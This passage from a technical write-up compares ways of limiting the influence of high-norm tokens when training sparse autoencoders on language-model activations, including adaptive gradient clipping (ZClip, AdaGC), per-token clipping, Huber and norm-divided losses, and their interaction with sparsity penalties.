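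These rough estimates leave out the encoder's gradients and any alignment between the gradients from ordinary tokens, both of which would increase the usual gradient norm. Logging the norm before clipping shows how often the limit applies.

Gradient clipping also can't stop tokens with large activation norms from affecting the weights through steps other than gradient updates. Mendoza-Smith trains on raw activations from every position of 128-token sequences and periodically resets dead features, pointing each one in the direction of the largest reconstruction error in the current batch. With 256 tokens per batch, about 86% of batches contain at least one token from the start of a sequence. If these first tokens have very large norms at that layer, many dead features could be reset to the direction of the same token's error. Choosing the token with the largest error relative to its norm would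 remove this bias toward high-norm tokens.

### The same limit in two language models

Most evidence on gradient clipping comes from training language models, where the effect of a clipping limit of 1 depends partly on batch size. Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, trained small Greek and English models with this limit and 8,192 tokens per step. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run with the same limit and about 4.7 million tokens per step.

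Averaging over roughly 576 times as many tokens shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of about 24, so, all else being equal, a clipping limit of 1 would apply much less often in the second run. After training settled, clipping was active on only 0.16% of that run's steps.

Clipping should help most with rare events like these. Each lasted a single step, and training recovered immediately. *OPEN-1B* links these events to unusual batches, such as those with few distinct tokens. As a further safeguard, the run skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient's length exceeded 5. Only two batches triggered this, with gradient lengths of 5.78 and 6.88.

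### Limits that adapt during training

Gradients often become shorter as a model learns, so a limit that works early in training can be too loose later. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, replace the fixed limit with one based on recent gradient lengths. Their method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these lengths, and measures how unusual the current gradient is by

z = (‖g‖ − μ) / σ

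If z exceeds 2.5, ZClip shortens the gradient to μ + (2.5²/z)σ. For example, suppose the mean μ is 0.2, the standard deviation σ is 0.05 and a gradient has length 0.9. Then z is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.05 = 14, and ZClip shortens the gradient to about 0.22. A fixed limit of 1 would leave this gradient unchanged, although it is 4.5 times the mean. The more extreme the gradient, the closer its new length is to the mean. ZClip then updates its statistics with the shortened length, so that one spike doesn't raise the limit for the next.

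Kumar and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.001, they counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit of 1 and none with ZClip. An older method, AutoClip, which takes its limit from a percentile of all earlier gradient lengths, also had no spikes. Its final test loss was 2.20, compared with 2.18 for ZClip, so most of the gain over the fixed limit's 2.33 seems to come from adapting the limit at all. The final training losses show where the advantage appears:

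| Learning rate | Fixed limit of 1 | ZClip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 |

At 0.003, only the fixed limit failed. At 0.005, both runs diverged because the gradient stayed large and both methods clipped continuously. An adaptive limit can detect a large gradient only if most gradients are smaller, so it would not detect large tokens that appear in every SAE batch.

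Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGC*, give each weight tensor, such as one layer's weight matrix, its own limit. This limit is 1.04 times a running average of that tensor's past gradient lengths:

g_i* = g_i × min(1, 1.04 γ_i / ‖g_i‖)

where γ_i is the average for tensor i. The method uses ordinary global clipping for the first 100 steps, when gradients are long and unsteady. Like ZClip, it puts the shortened lengths into the average. Wang and colleagues counted a spike whenever the training loss moved at least ten standard deviations away from its recent average:

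| Model | Steps | Spikes with global clipping | Spikes with ZClip | Spikes with AdaGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 9,000 | 3 | No figure | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19,000 | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x1B | 36,000 | 52 | No figure | 0 |
| ERNIE 10B-A1.4B | 21,000 | 2 | No figure | 0 |

The evidence that AdaGC prevents spikes is stronger than the evidence that it produces better models. On Llama-2 7B, average accuracy rose from 49.69% with global clipping to 51.01% with AdaGC. But accuracy ranged from 48.88% to 51.04% across the twelve AdaGC settings tested on that model, so the worst setting did worse than global clipping. On ERNIE, the reported gain was 2.48 points when Adam's ε was 10⁻¹⁵, but global clipping with the more common ε of 10⁻⁸ scored 28.09, almost the same as AdaGC's 28.19.

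Adam's β2 setting also affected the spikes. On Mixtral, spikes recurred with β2 = 0.999, and lowering it to 0.95 helped even without AdaGC. In the earlier single-weight example, β2 = 0.95 would reduce the step from 30 times the usual size to 4.5 times, because the average squared gradient adjusts faster. SAE recipes commonly use 0.999 or higher, which makes a rare large gradient more disruptive.

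### Spikes that reach only a few features

Per-tensor clipping limits are coarser in an SAE than in a language model because an SAE has only one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix. All its decoder directions share one limit, so a spike confined to a few features can still do damage after clipping.

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features and a gradient of length 1 is normally spread evenly over them, so each feature's part has length 1/256. If a large token then dominates the batch and activates 64 features, clipping the gradient to length 1 still leaves each of them with a part of length 1/8, 32 times the usual length. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, Adam moves these features about 22 times as far as in an ordinary step. With β1 = 0.9, the first step is about 3 times as large as usual, and momentum moves the features further in later steps.

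A separate limit for each feature would address this, but it would be hard to set from the feature's past gradients. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 appears in only about 4% of batches of 4,096 tokens. Most of its past gradients are therefore zero, and a limit based on their average would clip the gradients from nearly every genuine activation.

### Clipping each token separately

To change how much individual tokens count, the program has to clip before it averages. If g_t is the gradient from token t alone, the new batch gradient is

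(1/B) × Σ g_t × min(1, C / ‖g_t‖)

where C is the limit for one token. This turns the batch gradient away from large tokens. In a batch with 4 tokens that are 50 times as long as the other 4,092, each long token's gradient starts at 2,500 times the ordinary size. If C is 10 times the ordinary size, their combined share of the summed gradient sizes falls from 71% to 1%.

Differentially private training also clips each example's gradient, to limit how much the model can reveal about any one example. The SAE recipes above clip only the gradient of the whole batch.

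A separate gradient for every token would take far too much memory in a large SAE, but the program needs only its length. In an SAE that doesn't subtract b_dec before encoding, and leaving sparsity penalties aside, this length follows from the gradients for the encoder, the decoder and their biases:

‖g_t‖² = 4‖r‖² (1 + Σ f_i²) + 4 (1 + ‖x‖²) Σ (r · d_i)²

Both sums run over the active features. The program can compute this while it reconstructs the token, then multiply the token's loss by min(1, C/‖g_t‖). It has to treat that factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the factor smaller.

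### Losses that grow more slowly

A robust loss also gives each token its own weight, without a separate clipping step. Let r = x − x̂ be a token's reconstruction error and e = ‖r‖ its length. The unsquared norm uses e itself as the loss instead of e². Huber loss follows the squared error up to a cutoff δ and a straight line after that:

H(e) = e² if e ≤ δ, and 2δe − δ² if e > δ

A third option is the norm-divided loss, e²/‖x‖², which measures the error relative to the norm of the token's activation vector x. It therefore gives less weight to tokens with large norms, even when the SAE reconstructs them well.

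For each of these losses, the gradients are those of the squared error multiplied by a weight q:

gradient for d_i = −2 q f_i r

gradient for w_i = −2 q (r · d_i) x

The unsquared norm has q = 1/(2e), and the norm-divided loss has q = 1/‖x‖². For Huber loss, q is 1 below the cutoff δ and δ/e above it.

Huber loss protects an autoencoder from outliers less than it protects an ordinary regression. In a regression, an outlier is often a wrong target with a normal input. The gradient is the error times the input, so when Huber loss caps the error, it also limits the gradient. In an autoencoder, the same vector is both input and target. If a token's vector becomes c times longer and its relative error stays the same, the weight q falls by a factor of c, but f_i, r and x each grow by a factor of c. The gradient for each direction therefore grows by a factor of c instead of c². The gradient grows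 at the same rate under the unsquared norm, and only the norm-divided loss removes this growth entirely.

*Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning* (2014) applies Huber loss to archetypal analysis, which is related to SAEs because it describes each data point as a mixture of a few representative points. The method applies the loss to the length of each point's whole error vector. It minimizes this loss by repeatedly solving a weighted squared-error problem, giving smaller weights to points with large errors.

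Huber loss can also treat each coordinate separately. *Studying Very Low Resolution Recognition Using Deep Networks* (2016) gives the formula for single numbers and reports that the loss reduced classification errors on two image datasets with 15% outliers. In an SAE, the two versions can differ a lot. Suppose a token's error is 1,000 in one coordinate and 0.3 in each of the other 4,095. With a cutoff of 19 for the whole error, Huber loss scales the gradient in every coordinate by about 0.019, so the ordinary coordinates have little effect. With a cutoff of 1 for each coordinate, the large error's gradient is limited to 1, while the others remain at 0.3.

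The second version suits massive activations, which occupy only a few coordinates, and it preserves the token's ordinary information. But it would miss a large error spread over many coordinates. It also doesn't fully bound the gradient, because the encoder's input x and the feature activations f_i can still be very large.

### How much a large token still counts

The table compares a token whose activation vector is 50 times as long as usual with an ordinary token. In the third column, both have the same relative error, as they might early in training. In the fourth, the SAE has learned the long token so well that both have the same absolute error. The last column shows the share of the summed gradient sizes that comes from 4 long tokens in a batch of 4,096, given equal relative errors.

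| Method | Weight on the squared error | Gradient at equal relative error | Gradient at equal absolute error | Share from the 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, with or without global clipping | Same for all tokens | 2,500 | 50 | 71% |
| Huber, cutoff at 5 times an ordinary error | 1, or δ/e above the cutoff | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| Unsquared norm | 1/(2e) | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| Per-token clipping at 10 times an ordinary gradient | min(1, C/‖g_t‖) | 10 | 10 | 1% |
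| Norm-divided loss | 1/‖x‖² | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

With Huber loss, the share depends on the cutoff. It is 5%, as with the unsquared norm, if the cutoff equals the size of an ordinary error, and 33% if the cutoff is 10 times that size.

These shares can understate the risk of using the unsquared norm, because the gradients from large tokens tend to point in the same direction. Four aligned gradients of length 50 add up to a length of 200, while 4,092 gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to only about 64. The four large tokens could therefore still dominate the update to a weight that both groups affect. With the norm-divided loss, their gradients add up to a length of 4.

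The fourth column matters later in training. In Delisle and Tan's finished SAEs, only a tiny part of the error lay along the dominant direction, so their large tokens may have been closer to this case. Huber loss has no effect on errors below its cutoff. The unsquared norm gives equal weights to tokens with equal errors, so it doesn't help either. The large token's gradient is still 50 times as large as an ordinary token's because f_i and x remain large.

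None of these losses removes a constant offset. In the toy case where every token has a norm of about 1,000, dividing each token's loss by its squared norm is nearly the same as dividing the whole loss by a million. Features that an offset has pushed below zero get no gradient from any of these losses.

The norm-divided loss also gives too much weight to tokens with small norms. A token with a tenth of the typical norm gets 100 times the typical weight, even if its activation is mostly noise. Centering can worsen this, because a token close to the mean has a norm near zero once the mean is subtracted. Adding a constant to ‖x‖² in the denominator limits the weight of such tokens.

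### The balance with sparsity

Changing the loss also changes the relative strength of the sparsity penalty. In the earlier JumpReLU example, a feature had to remove 1% of an ordinary token's squared error to be worth its penalty, but only 0.0004% on a token with 50 times the norm. The unsquared norm raises the second figure to about 0.02%. The norm-divided loss requires 1% on both tokens, so a high norm no longer makes extra active features worthwhile.

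An L1 penalty needs more care. Suppose one feature with a decoder direction of length 1 reconstructs a token of length a that points in its direction. With the norm-divided loss, the total is (a − f)²/a² + λf, and the best activation is

f = a − λa²/2

With λ = 0.01, this reduces an activation of 1 by only 0.5%, but it shrinks an activation of 50 to 37.5 and one of 200 to zero. The penalty grows with the token's length ‖x‖ while the reconstruction loss doesn't, so the autoencoder would stop representing very long tokens. Dividing the penalty by ‖x‖ as well makes the best activation a − λa/2, so activations shrink by the same fraction at every length.

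The unsquared norm pairs more naturally with L1. Multiplying all inputs and activations by the same number multiplies both parts of the loss by that number, so λ keeps its meaning when the data's scale changes. At least one SAE training library has combined the two for this reason, which has nothing to do with outliers. The shrinkage also takes a different form. If the token has a further error of length s that this feature can't reduce, the best activation is

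f = a − λs / √(1 − λ²)

for λ below 1. A feature therefore loses more of its activation when the rest of the reconstruction is poor. With squared error, L1 takes away λ/2 whatever the remaining error.

TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty to rebalance when the loss changes, but changing the loss doesn't change how they select features. A token with a large activation norm still gets higher feature scores than a token with a smaller norm in the same direction, and in BatchTopK it can still use up active features that would otherwise go to other tokens in the batch.

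### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

No published study seems to compare SAEs trained with Huber loss to SAEs trained with squared error. There is also no direct evidence on how Huber loss, the unsquared norm or per-token clipping affects dead features. The few related experiments each test only part of the idea.

Naihin and Stambler reweighted the loss for BatchTopK SAEs, but this closed little of the gap to their cosine-scored SAE in detecting concepts. The encoder still gave inflated scores to tokens with large norms, so BatchTopK selected the same kind of features, which fire mostly on those tokens. This is good evidence that changing the loss doesn't fix feature selection.

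It provides less evidence about training stability, because the reweighting corrected only a mild imbalance between broad groups of tokens. A token whose gradient is 2,500 times the ordinary size might respond very differently to reweighting.

Naihin and Stambler also tried their cosine encoder with a loss they call postnorm-MSE, apparently a squared error on normalized activations. The learned exponent a, which sets how strongly scores depend on a token's length, became negative, whereas it had settled at about 0.26 with the ordinary loss. With a negative exponent, longer tokens get lower scores than shorter ones at equal alignment and with zero biases. The loss can therefore influence how an encoder uses length, but only if the encoder has a parameter for it.

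The fraction of variance unexplained, a common alternative to the raw squared error, divides the squared error by the variance of the data. This corrects for the scale of a dataset but, unlike the norm-divided loss, keeps the relative weights of tokens that share the same variance estimate. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes SAEs trained with this loss on activations from every layer of Pythia models. Their reconstruction was comparable to that of SAEs from other studies, though those SAEs differed in other ways too.

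If the program estimates the variance separately for each batch, this loss behaves like a mild form of global clipping. A batch of 4,096 tokens with four of norm 50 and the rest of norm 1 has an average squared norm of 3.4. If we ignore the mean, dividing by the variance makes every gradient in that batch 3.4 times smaller than in a batch without high-norm tokens. The four high-norm tokens still account for 71% of the summed gradient sizes.

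Gao and colleagues' per-token scaling, by contrast, minimizes relative error. They trained very large SAEs with it, so a loss of this kind can work at scale. But because they also rescaled the encoder's inputs, their results don't isolate the effect of the norm-divided loss.

### Worse reconstruction of large tokens

Every method that reduces the weight of tokens with large norms also reduces the pressure to reconstruct them accurately. In Llama-2-7B, the first token has a norm of about 3,040 and an ordinary token about 19, so a 10% error is 304 on the first token and 1.9 on the ordinary one. Squared error weights the first token's error about 25,600 times as heavily as the ordinary token's, the unsquared norm weights it 160 times as heavily, and the norm-divided loss weights both equally.

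The equal treatment is useful for finding features in ordinary text. It is risky if the reconstruction replaces the model's own activations, since an error of 304 is 16 times the length of an ordinary token's activation vector, and later tokens may depend on the first one as an attention sink.

A higher Huber cutoff or per-token limit gives tokens with large activations more influence on training. This should improve their reconstruction, but it also lets them change the shared weights more. Measuring the error separately on these tokens and on ordinary ones shows the tradeoff. Inserting the reconstructions into the language model shows whether the extra error on large-activation tokens affects its predictions.
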